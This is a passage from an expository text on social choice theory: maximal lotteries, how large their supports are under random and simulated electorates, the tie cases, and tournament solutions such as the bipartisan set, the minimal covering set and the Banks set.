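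Independent margins satisfy both conditions if each has a density that is symmetric about 0. Their distributions can differ, so one pair's margins may typically be a thousand times larger than another's. The conditions also cover a random tournament, in which a fair coin flip decides each pair and all wins count the same. Reeves and Fisher had already found a formula for the probability of each support size in that case, in *Optimal strategies for random tournament games* (1995). Roberts extended the formula in 2004 to independent margins that all follow one symmetric distribution. Brandl's version requires neither independence nor a common distribution.

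Neither symmetry nor regularity is enough on its own. A distribution that always returns the zero matrix is symmetric, but every lottery is then maximal. A distribution that always returns rock-paper-scissors is regular, but the support of the maximal lottery then always has three members.

### Reversing margins to prove the formula

The proof compares matrices that differ only in the direction of some margins. It first derives the probability that the lottery uses all m alternatives for odd m.

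A skew-symmetric matrix of odd size is singular, so some non-zero vector v of weights draws with every alternative, though some of the weights may be negative. Reversing the margins between a set T of alternatives and the rest flips the signs of the weights in T without changing their sizes. For example, if a beats b and c, and b beats c, each by a margin of 1, then the weights (1, −1, 1) for a, b and c draw with all three alternatives. Reversing the two margins that involve b gives a cycle, with weights (1, 1, 1).

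With probability 1, none of the weights in v is 0. If one were, reversing the margins around the alternatives with negative weights would turn v into a maximal lottery that draws with an alternative it does not use, so the reversed matrix would have several maximal lotteries. By regularity, such matrices have probability 0, and by symmetry so do the original matrices. So v is unique up to a constant factor, because two vectors with different directions could be combined to produce a weight of 0.

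There are 2^m ways to assign signs to the weights. Multiplying v by −1 makes no difference, so only 2^(m−1) patterns are distinct. Reversals turn any pattern into any other, so by symmetry they are all equally likely. Only the pattern in which all weights have the same sign yields a lottery, and its probability is 2^(−(m−1)).

Now take a smaller odd-sized set S with k members. Brandl proves that the margins within S inherit both conditions. So with probability 2^(−(k−1)), some lottery uses all of S and draws with each member. It is maximal for the full set of alternatives only if none of the m − k outsiders beats it. Reversing all the margins between some outsiders and the other alternatives switches those outsiders between winning and losing against the lottery. The 2^(m−k) patterns of wins and losses are therefore equally likely, and the chance that all outsiders lose is 2^(−(m−k)). Multiplying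 the two probabilities gives

2^(−(k−1)) · 2^(−(m−k)) = 2^(−(m−1)).

The size k cancels out because a smaller set is more likely to support a lottery of its own, but that lottery must beat more alternatives outside the set.

With m ≥ 2 alternatives, each alternative belongs to exactly half of the odd-sized sets, so the lottery uses it with probability 1/2 and the support has m/2 members on average. For m ≥ 3, the standard deviation of the support's size is √m/2, so a lottery over 100 alternatives would usually use between 40 and 60 of them.

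A Condorcet winner exists when the support has one member, which happens with probability m/2^(m−1). That probability is 2% for ten alternatives and about one in 50,000 for twenty-one. If elections worked like this, maximal lotteries would nearly always randomise, and over a large part of the ballot.

### What simulated voters produce

Simulations that start from voters give much smaller supports. In the study with the five-voter example, Brandl and colleagues generated 100,000 electorates for each combination of 3, 5, 11 or 21 alternatives with various odd numbers of voters, from 3 to 501, all with strict rankings. They used the impartial anonymous culture model, which treats two electorates as the same if each ranking occurs equally often in both, and makes all the resulting classes equally likely.

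*A Theorist's View on Practical Preferential Voting Rules* (Brandt, 2018) gives the support sizes for lotteries based on the margins. The table compares simulations for 501 voters with the probabilities from Brandl's formula.

| Alternatives | Source of the margins | 1 in support | 3 in support | 5 in support | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Brandl's conditions | 31.3% | 62.5% | 6.3% | – |
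| 5 | simulated voters | 75.2% | 24.5% | 0.3% | – |
| 11 | Brandl's conditions | 1.1% | 16.1% | 45.1% | 37.7% |
| 11 | simulated voters | 48.3% | 43.9% | 7.5% | 0.3% |
| 21 | Brandl's conditions | 0.002% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 97.9% |
| 21 | simulated voters | 30.9% | 47.8% | 18.3% | 3.0% |

With 21 alternatives and 501 voters, the support contains 2.87 alternatives on average, compared with 10.5 under Brandl's conditions. If only the direction of each majority counts, the average is 3.18. The number of voters matters little once it is moderately large. For 21 alternatives, the share of electorates with a Condorcet winner falls from 41.7% with 5 voters to 31.8% with 51, and then only to 30.9% with 501.

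The size of the support ignores how evenly the lottery spreads its probability. To measure this, Brandl and colleagues also computed the Shannon entropy,

H(p) = −Σₓ p(x) log p(x),

where the sum runs over the support and the base of the logarithm is m. H is 0 when one alternative has probability 1, and it is 1 when all m alternatives are equally likely. The five-voter lottery (3/5, 1/5, 1/5) has entropy 0.87.

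On average, lotteries based on margins had clearly lower entropy than lotteries based only on the direction of majorities, and the gap widened with more voters or more alternatives. For large electorates, the average entropy of the margin-based lotteries fell slightly as voters were added. A lottery over k alternatives has entropy at most log k, so the distribution of support sizes limits this average, which must be below 0.3 with 21 alternatives and 501 voters. Random dictatorship, which picks a random voter's favourite, would have an average entropy of about 0.99 in the same electorates, because first places are spread almost evenly.

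Seedig (2015), in *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions*, reports simulations with a wider range of models. Each used 51 voters, between 5 and 30 alternatives and 100 runs per setting, and counted only the direction of majorities. The models included:

- Impartial culture, in which every voter independently draws a ranking and all rankings are equally likely.
- An urn model, which makes a ranking more likely each time a voter draws it, so that later voters tend to copy earlier ones.
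- A spatial model, which places voters and alternatives at random points in a square. Voters prefer alternatives that are closer to them.
- The Mallows model, in which voters' rankings scatter around a common reference ranking. Each pair that a voter puts in the opposite order lowers the probability of that ranking by a fixed factor, here 0.95.
- A mixture of four Mallows models with different reference rankings, which represents an electorate with several camps.

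In all of these models, the lottery excluded at least three quarters of the alternatives on average when there were ten or more. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig report that the lottery's support in the simulations averaged fewer than four alternatives when there were up to 30, under various assumptions about voters.

That summary does not hold for the random tournaments that Seedig also simulated, where the formula gives an average support of 15 for 30 alternatives. It also does not hold for Condorcet noise, a model in which voters judge each pair separately and agree with a reference ranking 55% of the time. The average support there was somewhat under half of the alternatives. Individual voters in this model can have cyclic preferences, unlike those in the other models.

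### Why rankings shrink the support

Brandl's symmetry condition fails even when voters rank at random. Suppose a voter draws a ranking of a, b and c, with all six equally likely. The voter's comparisons of a with b and of a with c agree whenever a comes first or last, which happens with probability 2/3. The correlation between M(a,b) and M(a,c) is therefore 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Under the symmetry condition it would have to be 0, because reversing the margins around b changes the sign of M(a,b) but not that of M(a,c).

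This correlation makes a large difference. For many voters the margins are approximately normal, and two normal variables with mean 0 and correlation r are both positive with probability

1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π).

With r = 0, a beats both rivals with probability 1/4, and adding the probabilities for all three alternatives gives the 75% from Brandl's formula. With r = 1/3, the probability is 30.4% for each alternative, so there is a Condorcet winner 91.2% of the time. The gap between the two totals grows with the number of alternatives. For four alternatives, Brandt puts the probability of a Condorcet winner under impartial culture at 82% or more, compared with 50% from the formula. For seven, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig cite a lower bound of 63%, compared with 11% from the formula.

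The normal approximation also suggests why large supports are so rare. Under impartial culture with many voters, the margins behave as if

M(x,y) = u(x) − u(y) + e(x,y),

where u(x) is a random score for each alternative, e(x,y) is a separate random term for each pair, and all of these are independent with equal variance. This reproduces the correlation of 1/3. If only the scores mattered, the alternative with the highest score would beat all the others. If only the separate terms mattered, Brandl's conditions would hold and the lottery would use half of the alternatives on average. Two thirds of the variance of each margin comes from the scores. With 21 alternatives, the highest score is typically about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, so its holder beats an alternative with an average score about 97% of the time. Cycles mostly arise among the few alternatives near the top.

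The 21-alternative simulations of Brandl and colleagues use impartial anonymous culture, which is almost the same as impartial culture at this size. Impartial anonymous culture is equivalent to drawing rankings from an urn that starts with one ball for each ranking and gains another copy of whichever ranking is drawn. There are about 5 × 10¹⁹ rankings of 21 alternatives, so 501 extra balls hardly change the odds. The drop from 10.5 to 2.87 therefore comes almost entirely from each voter having a consistent ranking, and does not require voters to agree with each other.

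Agreement between voters reduces the support further. If 55% of a large population prefers x to y, the expected margin for x among n randomly drawn voters is n/10, with a standard deviation of only about √n. A majority prefers x in about 76% of samples of 51 voters and about 99% of samples of 501. When the population's majorities follow a single ranking of the alternatives, a larger electorate is therefore more likely to reproduce that ranking and so to have a Condorcet winner. A larger electorate is also more likely to reproduce a cycle if the population has one.

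Seedig found in the simulations that more voters made Condorcet winners more frequent in the spatial and Mallows models but had little effect in the urn models, which have no common order fixed in advance. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig report that even with 15 voters, the spatial model produced a Condorcet winner 98% of the time for three alternatives and 59% for fifty.

Brandl and colleagues treat their simulated support sizes as upper bounds for real elections, because impartial models are known to underestimate how often Condorcet winners occur. Real data support this. Seedig examined 354 tournaments from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and all but nine had a Condorcet winner. In those nine, the uncovered set had at most four members, although one of the tournaments had 242 alternatives. The uncovered set always contains the support of the lottery based only on the direction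 of majorities. That support has an odd number of members, and more than one when there is no Condorcet winner, so it had exactly three in all nine cases.

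## What happens when there are ties

An electorate can have several maximal lotteries when it has an even number of voters or at least one indifferent voter. The conditions that define a maximal lottery are linear, so these lotteries form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a segment, triangle or pyramid. Every maximal lottery is a mixture of the polytope's finitely many corners, so listing the corners describes the whole set.

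Any two maximal lotteries draw against each other, but they can perform differently against an alternative that neither uses.

### Two alternatives with equal support

Suppose 500 of 1,000 voters prefer a to b and the other 500 prefer b to a. Every lottery over a and b is then maximal. If one voter switches from b to a, a wins 501 to 499 and gets probability 1. If the winner were instead the favourite of a randomly chosen voter, the switch would raise a's probability from 50% to 50.1%.

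Brandl, Brandt and Seedig show that if a rule returns only the even lottery in a tie, the same ballots can produce different answers depending on which alternatives we group together. Suppose half of the voters rank a, b, c and the other half c, b, a. Every voter puts a and b next to each other, so we can treat them as two versions of one option that ties with c. Splitting ties evenly gives this option a probability of 1/2, and a gets half of that, or 1/4. But every voter also puts b and c next to each other, and if we treat those two as versions of one option that ties with a, then a gets 1/2. They prove that if a rule respects such groupings and ever gives both of two alternatives a positive probability, it must allow every lottery between them.

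### Two opposed halves

In the electorate just described, each voter has a counterpart with the opposite ranking, so all three margins are 0. Every lottery is therefore maximal, including the one that always picks b, which no voter ranks first. The set of maximal lotteries is a triangle with a, b and c at its corners. Likewise, if half the voters rank m alternatives in one order and the other half rank them in the reverse order, every lottery over the m alternatives is maximal.

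Such an electorate can arise from two groups that agree on the outcome. Take three voters who rank a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Their majorities form a symmetric cycle, so the only maximal lottery is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Three more voters with the opposite rankings form the reverse cycle, which has the same unique lottery. Among all six voters every pair ties, so every lottery is maximal. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig use such an example to separate two versions of a consistency condition. A lottery that is maximal for both groups is always maximal for the combined electorate, because its expected margins are non-negative in each group, and so are their sums. But combining the groups can also make other lotteries maximal.

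### One indifferent voter

Brandl, Brandt and Stricker describe an example with three voters in which only one pair of alternatives ties. The first voter ranks a, b, c and the second ranks c, a, b. The third ranks b first and is indifferent between a and c. The margins are M(a,b) = 1, M(b,c) = 1 and M(a,c) = 0.

The expected margin of a lottery p against a is −p(b), so a maximal lottery can't use b. That leaves lotteries that pick a with probability λ and c with probability 1 − λ. They draw with a and with c, and their expected margin against b is

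λ·1 + (1 − λ)(−1) = 2λ − 1.

This is non-negative when λ is at least 1/2. The maximal lotteries therefore form the segment from (1/2, 0, 1/2) to (1, 0, 0).

The outcome that always picks a is maximal because a never loses. More surprisingly, c can get up to half of the probability, although it loses to b and beats nothing. This is possible because a's win over b offsets c's loss to b. If a beats b by M(a,b) and b beats c by M(b,c), the same calculation limits c's probability to M(a,b)/(M(a,b) + M(b,c)), which falls as b's margin over c grows but stays above 0.

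If the third voter breaks the tie by ranking b, c, a, then c beats a by 1 and the majorities form a symmetric cycle. The only maximal lottery is then (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). This raises the probability of b, the third voter's favourite, from 0 in every earlier maximal lottery to 1/3.

### Several lotteries without a tied pair

The fourteen-voter table has no tied pair but has two maximal lotteries, p = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) and q = (1/2, 0, 1/4, 1/4). We can now show that the full set is the segment between them. Some mixtures of p and q use all four alternatives, and each alternative that some maximal lottery uses draws with all of them. So the probabilities of any maximal lottery, which we can write as a, b, c and d for short, must satisfy four equations:

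- against a: −2b + 2c − 2d = 0
- against b: 2a − 2c − 2d = 0
- against c: −2a + 2b + 4d = 0
- against d: 2a + 2b − 4c = 0

The first two equations give c = b + d and a = b + 2d. Substituting these into the other two gives 0 = 0, so those two are redundant. The probabilities sum to 1, so 3b + 4d = 1. This leaves one free variable, and the solutions range from p, where d = 0, to q, where b = 0.

Two equations are redundant because the Pfaffian is 0. If d's win over c has size α and all the other wins stay at 2, the Pfaffian is 8 − 2α, which is 0 only at α = 4. The third equation becomes (α − 4)d = 0, so the probability of d must be 0 unless α = 4. If it is 0, the fourth equation makes the probability of b 0, which makes those of a and c 0 too, so no lottery draws with all four alternatives.

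On either side of α = 4 the maximal lottery is unique:

- If α is below 4, it is p. Its expected margin against d is (4 − α)/3, which is positive.
- If α is above 4, d beats p. The unused alternative is then b, and the lottery gives a probability α/(α + 4) and c and d 2/(α + 4) each.

As α falls towards 4 from above, the second lottery approaches q. So on one side of the tie the unique maximal lottery is at or near one end of the segment, and on the other side it is near the other end. At the tie itself, every lottery on the segment is maximal.

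### The essential set

When there are several maximal lotteries, they can have different supports. Dutta and Laslier (1999), in *Comparison functions and choice correspondences*, combine these supports into the essential set, which contains every alternative that gets positive probability in at least one maximal lottery. The essential set is also the largest support. If we choose, for each member, a maximal lottery that gives it positive probability, the average of these lotteries is also maximal and gives every member positive probability. In a tournament, where there is only one maximal lottery, the essential set is the bipartisan set.

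The indifferent voter's electorate has the essential set {a, c}, and the fourteen-voter table has {a, b, c, d}. Both sets have even size, so neither electorate has a unique maximal lottery, whose support would have odd size. Dutta and Laslier give a larger example with two groups of three alternatives, in which some of the majorities have a variable size α. The essential set is the first group when α is below 2, all six alternatives when α = 2, and the second group when α is above 2. Increasing α from just below 2 to just above it therefore replaces every member of the essential set, although it reverses no majority and doesn't change which majorities are larger than others.

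When there is a Condorcet winner, ties between the other alternatives have no effect. Dutta and Laslier prove a more general result, which they call independence of losers. If the margins change only between alternatives outside the essential set, the essential set stays the same. No maximal lottery uses those alternatives, so the changes don't affect its expected margins and it remains maximal. By the equalizer theorem, each outside alternative lost to at least one of these lotteries before the change, and it still does, so it can't enter the set. The same argument applied from the new margins to the old ones shows that the set of maximal lotteries also stays the same. In an election with ten alternatives and a Condorcet winner, 36 of the 45 margins are between losers, and all 36 could be ties without affecting the result.

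### Strict maximal lotteries

A rule that must return a single lottery could choose a maximal lottery that gives positive probability to every alternative in the essential set. *On the Tradeoff between Economic Efficiency and Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Aziz, Brandt and Brill, 2013) defines strict maximal lotteries as those with the largest support. It identifies them with the quasi-strict maximal lotteries, against which every alternative outside the support strictly loses.

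A quasi-strict maximal lottery always uses the whole essential set, because every alternative it leaves out strictly loses to it, while each member of the essential set draws with it. The converse can fail. In the electorate with the indifferent voter, the lottery (1/2, 0, 1/2) uses the whole essential set {a, c}, but it isn't quasi-strict because b is outside that set and draws with it. The lotteries with λ strictly between 1/2 and 1 use the whole set and are quasi-strict.

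The quasi-strict lotteries are the points in the interior of the polytope. For a segment, these are all points except the two ends. At each boundary point, either a member of the essential set has probability zero or an alternative outside it draws against the lottery. A polytope always has interior points (a single point counts as its own interior), so there is always a quasi-strict maximal lottery.

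Aziz and colleagues also state that weakening an alternative outside the essential set leaves the strict maximal lotteries unchanged. Their support does stay the same, but the set of lotteries can grow. Suppose the third of the three voters becomes indifferent between all the alternatives. That weakens b, which now loses to a by 2 and only ties with c. The essential set is still {a, c}, but every mixture of a and c is now maximal, including the lottery that always picks c. When the maximal lottery is unique, this can't happen, and the largest support and quasi-strictness also coincide.

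The essential set also constrains the dimension of the polytope. Start from a quasi-strict lottery and change its probabilities slightly. The outside alternatives still lose and the positive probabilities stay positive. The lottery therefore remains maximal as long as it uses no outside alternative, draws with every member of the essential set E and has probabilities that sum to 1. The number of independent equations in the requirement to draw is the rank of the submatrix of M on E, which gives

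dimension = |E| − 1 − rank.

When two alternatives tie, the rank is 0 and the set of maximal lotteries has dimension 1, so it is a segment. When three alternatives all tie, the rank is also 0 but the dimension is 2, so the set is a triangle. In the fourteen-voter table, the rank is 2, so the dimension is 4 − 1 − 2 = 1.

The rank of a skew-symmetric matrix is always even. If the essential set has even size, the set of maximal lotteries therefore has odd dimension, so it contains at least a segment. If the essential set has odd size, the dimension is even, so the set of maximal lotteries is either a single point or at least two-dimensional. Brandl's result that a unique maximal lottery has a support of odd size is a special case.

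### How far a few votes can move the lottery

Near a tie, a single ballot can have a large effect. With a thousand copies of each of the three voters, 1,000 of the 3,000 voters are indifferent between a and c. If one of them ranks a above c, then a is the Condorcet winner and gets probability 1. If that voter ranks c above a, the majorities form a cycle with margins of 1,000, 1,000 and 1. The lottery is then (1000/2001, 1/2001, 1000/2001), so this one ballot changes a's probability from 1 to just under 1/2.

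Both outcomes are at or near an end of the segment from (1/2, 0, 1/2) to (1, 0, 0). In general, a small enough change in the margins can move the maximal lottery a long way within the old set of maximal lotteries, but not far outside it. This is because if a sequence of margin matrices approaches M and their maximal lotteries approach some lottery p, then p is maximal for M. The expected margins of those lotteries are never negative, so in the limit the expected margins of p under M aren't negative either. Mathematicians call this property upper hemicontinuity.

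The support is less stable. For the 3,000 voters, b is outside the essential set, but it enters the support when one voter ranks c above a. Upper hemicontinuity ensures only that b's probability is small, here one in 2,001.

The jump also loses few expected votes. If no margin changes by more than δ, then a lottery that is maximal for the new margins has an expected margin of at least −δ against every alternative under the old ones. The voter who broke the tie between a and c changed one margin by 1. So under the original 3,000 ballots, the new lottery does not lose to any alternative by more than one vote on average, although its probabilities may be very different from those of the old lottery.

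Brandl, Brandt and Seedig prove that every corner of the old set of maximal lotteries is the limit of unique maximal lotteries of nearby electorates. If the lottery at the corner has a support of odd size, they add a small group of voters whose majorities form a cycle on that support. They choose the sizes of these majorities so that the lottery draws with every member of the support and beats everything outside it. Adding the group in a small enough proportion makes the lottery the only maximal one. If the support has even size, the lottery must draw with some alternative that it doesn't use. A different small group of voters brings that alternative in with a tiny probability, which gives a support of odd size.

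Only the second part of this construction needs an unused alternative that draws, and every lottery on the boundary with an even support has one. The construction therefore reaches the whole boundary. Whether it reaches the interior depends on the essential set:

- If the essential set has odd size, every point in the interior has an odd support, and small changes can reach all of them. Take a million voters over three alternatives, with every pair tied. Twenty more voters can create a cycle with margins of 10, 6 and 4, which makes (1/2, 3/10, 1/5) the only maximal lottery. Other small groups can produce any other proportions.
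- If the essential set has even size, small changes to a unique lottery can't reach the interior. Near an interior point, the members of the essential set all keep positive probability and the outside alternatives all lose. A unique maximal lottery there would have the essential set as its support, but its support can't have even size.

For two alternatives, this is why a near-tie never produces a lottery close to (1/2, 1/2). One side always gets everything.

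### How Rivest and Shen choose one lottery

Rivest and Shen wanted a voting system that always returns a single lottery. When several lotteries are maximal, they choose the one with the smallest sum of squared probabilities, Σₓ p(x)². Exactly one maximal lottery has the smallest sum, because a mixture of two different lotteries with equal sums has a smaller sum than either. It is also the maximal lottery closest to giving every alternative the same probability. The rule treats all alternatives alike, and standard quadratic programming software can compute the lottery.

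In the four cases above, the rule gives the following lotteries:

| Electorate | Corners of the set | Rivest and Shen's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two alternatives, 500 to 500 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Opposed halves, three alternatives | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| One indifferent voter | (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) | (1/2, 0, 1/2) |
| Fourteen voters | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/4, 1/4) | (2/5, 1/5, 3/10, 1/10) |

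The third choice is the endpoint that isn't quasi-strict, because the rule moves towards an even split until b draws against the lottery. Averaging the corners would always give a quasi-strict lottery, which here is (3/4, 0, 1/4).

No such rule can remove the jumps. With two alternatives, the probability of a is 0 on one side of the tie and 1 on the other. Setting it to 1/2 at the tie only divides the jump into two steps.

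The rule can also make the result depend on near-duplicates of an alternative. Suppose a and c tie, so each gets 1/2. Now add b, which every voter ranks next to c, so that half of the voters rank a, b, c and half rank c, b, a. All three pairs tie, and the rule gives each alternative 1/3, so adding a near-duplicate of c has reduced a's probability from 1/2 to 1/3. Rivest and Shen write that their system is independent of such clones under a careful definition. The set of maximal lotteries is independent of them, since a can have any probability from 0 to 1 both before and after b joins, but the lottery that the tie rule selects from the set is not.

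How often the rule matters depends on how evenly opinion is divided. Rivest and Shen simulated 10,000 elections, each with 100 voters and five candidates placed at random points on a sphere, where voters preferred closer candidates. The maximal lottery was unique in about 77.1% of the elections, and about 64.3% had a Condorcet winner. Since a Condorcet winner guarantees uniqueness, the elections with several maximal lotteries were all among the 35.7% without a Condorcet winner, and made up nearly two thirds of that group.

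This model makes ties unusually likely. The points on a sphere that are equally far from two candidates form a great circle, which divides the sphere into equal halves. Since voters are spread evenly over the sphere, each voter is equally likely to prefer either candidate. Each of the ten pairs of candidates therefore has the same 8% chance of a tie as in the coin-toss example, so an election has 0.8 ties on average.

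## The bipartisan set and other tournament solutions

When an odd number of voters have strict preferences, no two alternatives tie in a pairwise majority vote. The record of which alternative beats which is called a tournament. A tournament solution is a rule that picks a non-empty set of alternatives from every tournament, using only the wins and losses.

McGarvey proved in 1953 that any tournament on m alternatives can come from an election with m(m − 1) voters. His proof uses pairs of voters like those behind the fourteen-voter table. Adding one voter makes the number odd without reversing any majority, so every example below could come from an election with an odd number of voters.

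### Two parties choosing platforms

The tournament game is the margin game with every margin replaced by its sign, so a win counts 1 and a loss −1. Payoffs between different alternatives are all odd, so the game has exactly one equilibrium lottery, and its support has odd size. Laslier, Laffond and Le Breton (1993) named this support the bipartisan set in *The bipartisan set of a tournament game*. The essential set replaces it when there are ties.

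The bipartisan set is named after a contest in which two parties each choose a platform, and the party whose platform the majority prefers wins. The parties care only about winning, so a majority of one vote is worth as much as a landslide. If there is a Condorcet winner, both parties adopt it. Otherwise every platform loses to some other one, so a party whose choice is predictable will lose. In equilibrium both parties randomise, and the bipartisan set contains the platforms they might adopt. *Fundamentals of Social Choice Theory* (Myerson, 2013) also presents the bipartisan set as a solution for two-party competition.

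Real parties do not draw their platforms by lot, so Laslier (2000), in *Interpretation of electoral mixed strategies*, interprets a mixed strategy as an unclear platform that combines several alternatives. Each voter identifies the party with just one of these alternatives, and the number of voters who settle on a given alternative is proportional to its probability in the mixed strategy.

### A cycle inside a cycle

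Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, in *Tournament Solutions*, a handbook chapter, give an example with three voters and five alternatives. The voters' rankings are

- a, b, c, e, d
- d, c, a, b, e
- e, d, b, c, a

Every majority is 2 to 1, so all the margins are +1 or −1. Within the group {a, b, c}, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. All three beat e, e beats d, and d beats all three, so the group acts like a single alternative in a cycle with d and e. Thananopavarn's game has the same pattern and therefore the same lottery. The group, d and e get 1/3 each, and within the group a, b and c each get 1/9.

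All five alternatives are in the bipartisan set, but their probabilities don't follow their numbers of wins. Alternative a beats two others and gets 1/9, while e beats only d and gets 1/3. The probability of e is higher because no other alternative beats d.

### Covered alternatives

An alternative x covers y if x beats y and also beats everything that y beats. A covered alternative never gets positive probability. To prove this, let p be the equilibrium lottery and compare how x and y do against a random draw from it:

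- If the draw is neither x nor y, then x does at least as well as y, because x wins whenever y does.
- If the draw is y, then x wins and y gets 0.
- If the draw is x, then x gets 0 and y loses.

Against p, x therefore earns on average at least p(x) + p(y) more than y. If p(y) were positive, y would earn 0 on average, so x would earn more than 0. But no alternative earns more than 0 on average against a maximal lottery, so p(y) = 0.

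The uncovered set consists of the alternatives that no other alternative covers. These are exactly the alternatives that can reach every other alternative in at most two steps, because if x beats y but does not cover it, then y beats some z that beats x.

If every voter prefers x to y, then x covers y, because every voter who prefers y to z also prefers x to z. The bipartisan set therefore never includes such an alternative y. Brandt and Geist proved in 2014 that a tournament solution has this property only if it always picks from the uncovered set.

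The top cycle is the smallest non-empty set whose members all beat every alternative outside it. It is often large and can contain alternatives that everyone considers worse than some other alternative.

A tournament from the same handbook chapter separates these sets:

| Alternative | Beats |
|---|---|
| **a** | b, c, e |
| **b** | c, d |
| **c** | d, e |
| **d** | a, e |
| **e** | b |

The top cycle contains all five alternatives, because no smaller set beats everything outside it. The uncovered set is {a, b, c, d}. It excludes e because a beats both e and b, the only alternative that e beats. The bipartisan set is {a, b, d}. These three form a cycle and each get probability 1/3 in the maximal lottery, while c and e each beat one of them and lose to the other two.

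Alternative c is uncovered only because it beats e. Once we remove e, c beats only d, and b beats both c and d, so b covers c. Deleting covered alternatives can therefore cause others to become covered. The minimal covering set deals with this problem. A set B is a covering set if, whenever we add a single outsider to B, some member of B covers the outsider within the enlarged set. Dutta proved in 1988 that every tournament has a smallest covering set, contained in all the others. In the example it is {a, b, d}.

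### The chain of inclusions

In every tournament,

bipartisan set ⊆ minimal covering set ⊆ uncovered set ⊆ top cycle.

The last inclusion holds because each member of the top cycle beats every outsider, and outsiders beat only other outsiders. Every member of the top cycle therefore covers every outsider.

The middle inclusion holds because the uncovered set is a covering set and therefore contains the smallest one. Starting from any covered alternative, we can move to one that covers it and repeat until we reach an uncovered alternative. This search must end because covering has no cycles, and the final alternative covers all the earlier ones.

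Laslier and colleagues proved the first inclusion. Let B be a covering set and let q be the maximal lottery on B. If one alternative i outside B is added, some member of B covers i, so the maximal lottery on the enlarged set gives i no probability. That lottery is therefore also maximal on B, and since B has only one maximal lottery, it is q. Hence i does not beat q. The same argument applies to every alternative outside B, so no alternative in the tournament beats q. The maximal lottery of the whole tournament is therefore q, which uses only members of B.

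The first inclusion can also be strict. In one example, five alternatives, numbered 0 to 4, are arranged in a circle so that each beats the next two. Every alternative has two wins and two losses, and the equilibrium lottery gives each 1/5. A sixth alternative beats 0 and 2 and loses to 1, 3 and 4. Its expected margin against the lottery is −1/5, so it is not in the bipartisan set. But an alternative that covered it would have to beat both 0 and 2, and none does, so the minimal covering set has all six members.

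### The Banks set and the tournament equilibrium set

The Banks set comes from a model of committee voting. Under an amendment agenda, the committee votes between two alternatives, then between the winner and a third, and so on in a fixed order. The Banks set contains the alternatives that win under some order when all voters look ahead and vote strategically.

The Banks set can also be defined in terms of the tournament alone. Call a list of alternatives a chain if each beats all those after it. An alternative is in the Banks set if it heads some chain and no other alternative beats every member of that chain. In the five-alternative example, c heads the chain c, d, e. Neither a nor b beats all three, since a loses to d and b loses to e, so c is in the Banks set. The whole Banks set is {a, b, c, d}.

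Schwartz proposed the tournament equilibrium set in 1990. An alternative y is a serious challenger to x if the rule itself would choose y from the set of alternatives that beat x. A nonempty set is retentive if it contains all the serious challengers to each of its members. The tournament equilibrium set is the union of the retentive sets that contain no smaller retentive set. The definition is recursive but not circular, because the set of alternatives that beat x is always smaller than the full set.

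In the example, only d beats a, so d is the serious challenger to a. Both b and c beat d, and b beats c, so b is the serious challenger to d. Both a and e beat b, and a beats e, so a is the serious challenger to b. The set {a, b, d} is therefore retentive, and it is also the tournament equilibrium set. The bipartisan set and the tournament equilibrium set agree on every tournament with at most five alternatives.

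Schwartz proved that the tournament equilibrium set always lies inside the Banks set, and conjectured that every tournament has only one minimal retentive set. Later work showed that the tournament equilibrium set is monotonic and stable (both explained below) if and only if the conjecture is true. In 2013, a probabilistic argument showed that some tournament with about 10¹³⁶ alternatives violates it.

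### A tournament in which the two sets are disjoint

In 1995, Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton called it a challenging problem to determine whether the Banks set and the bipartisan set always share an alternative. Brandt and Grundbacher (2023), in *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint*, proved that they do not, using a tournament with 36 alternatives in which 9 form the bipartisan set and the other 27 form the Banks set. They found the tournament by hand and also verified it by computer.

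The nine alternatives form three 3-cycles, which are themselves arranged in a cycle. Each alternative beats four of the other eight and loses to four, so the lottery gives each probability 1/9. Each of the 27 alternatives outside this set beats four of the nine and loses to five, so its expected margin against the lottery is −1/9.

To keep the nine out of the Banks set, every chain headed by one of them needs another alternative that beats the entire chain. The longest chains within the nine have four members, two from one small cycle and two from the next. There are three ways to choose the cycles and three ways to choose a pair from each, so there are 27 such chains. For each chain, the construction includes an outsider that beats exactly those four of the nine. The difficulty was making this work for chains that also include outsiders lower down. Attempts to build a smaller example in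 the same way failed. An earlier computer search had shown that any example needs at least 11 alternatives, so the smallest has between 11 and 36.

The tournament equilibrium set lies inside the Banks set, so it can also be disjoint from the bipartisan set. The minimal covering set, however, always shares a member with the Banks set, so here it must contain at least one of the 27 alternatives outside the bipartisan set as well as the nine inside it. Those 27 occupy symmetric positions in the tournament, so the minimal covering set contains them all, and the lottery's support is a quarter of it.

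For these 36 alternatives, no outcome is possible under both party competition and strategic voting on an agenda. Each member of the bipartisan set beats 19 other alternatives, compared with 17 for each member of the Banks set. Nobody has suggested that such tournaments are common, and both sets contain only the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

### Monotonicity, stability and clones

A tournament solution is monotonic if a chosen alternative stays chosen when some of its losses become wins and nothing else changes. The bipartisan set is monotonic because an alternative a belongs to it exactly if a has a positive expected margin against the maximal lottery on the other alternatives.

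An alternative *a* is in the bipartisan set exactly when it beats *p*, the maximal lottery over the other alternatives. If *a* does not beat *p*, then *p* is still maximal when *a* is added, so *a* gets no probability. If *a* does beat *p*, then *p* is no longer maximal. The new maximal lottery must assign positive probability to *a*, because otherwise it would also be maximal over the other alternatives, where *p* is the only maximal lottery. Additional wins for *a* leave *p* unchanged and can only improve *a*'s result against it, so if *a* is in the bipartisan set, it stays there.

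A choice rule is stable if, for any two menus B and C that both contain a set X, it chooses X from each of them exactly when it chooses X from the combined menu. Removing unchosen alternatives therefore does not change a stable rule's choice. The bipartisan set is stable because each menu has only one maximal lottery. If the choice from both B and C is X, the same lottery on X is maximal for both menus. Nothing in either menu beats this lottery, so it is also maximal for the combined menu. Conversely, a lottery that is maximal for the combined menu and uses only alternatives in X is also maximal for B and for C.

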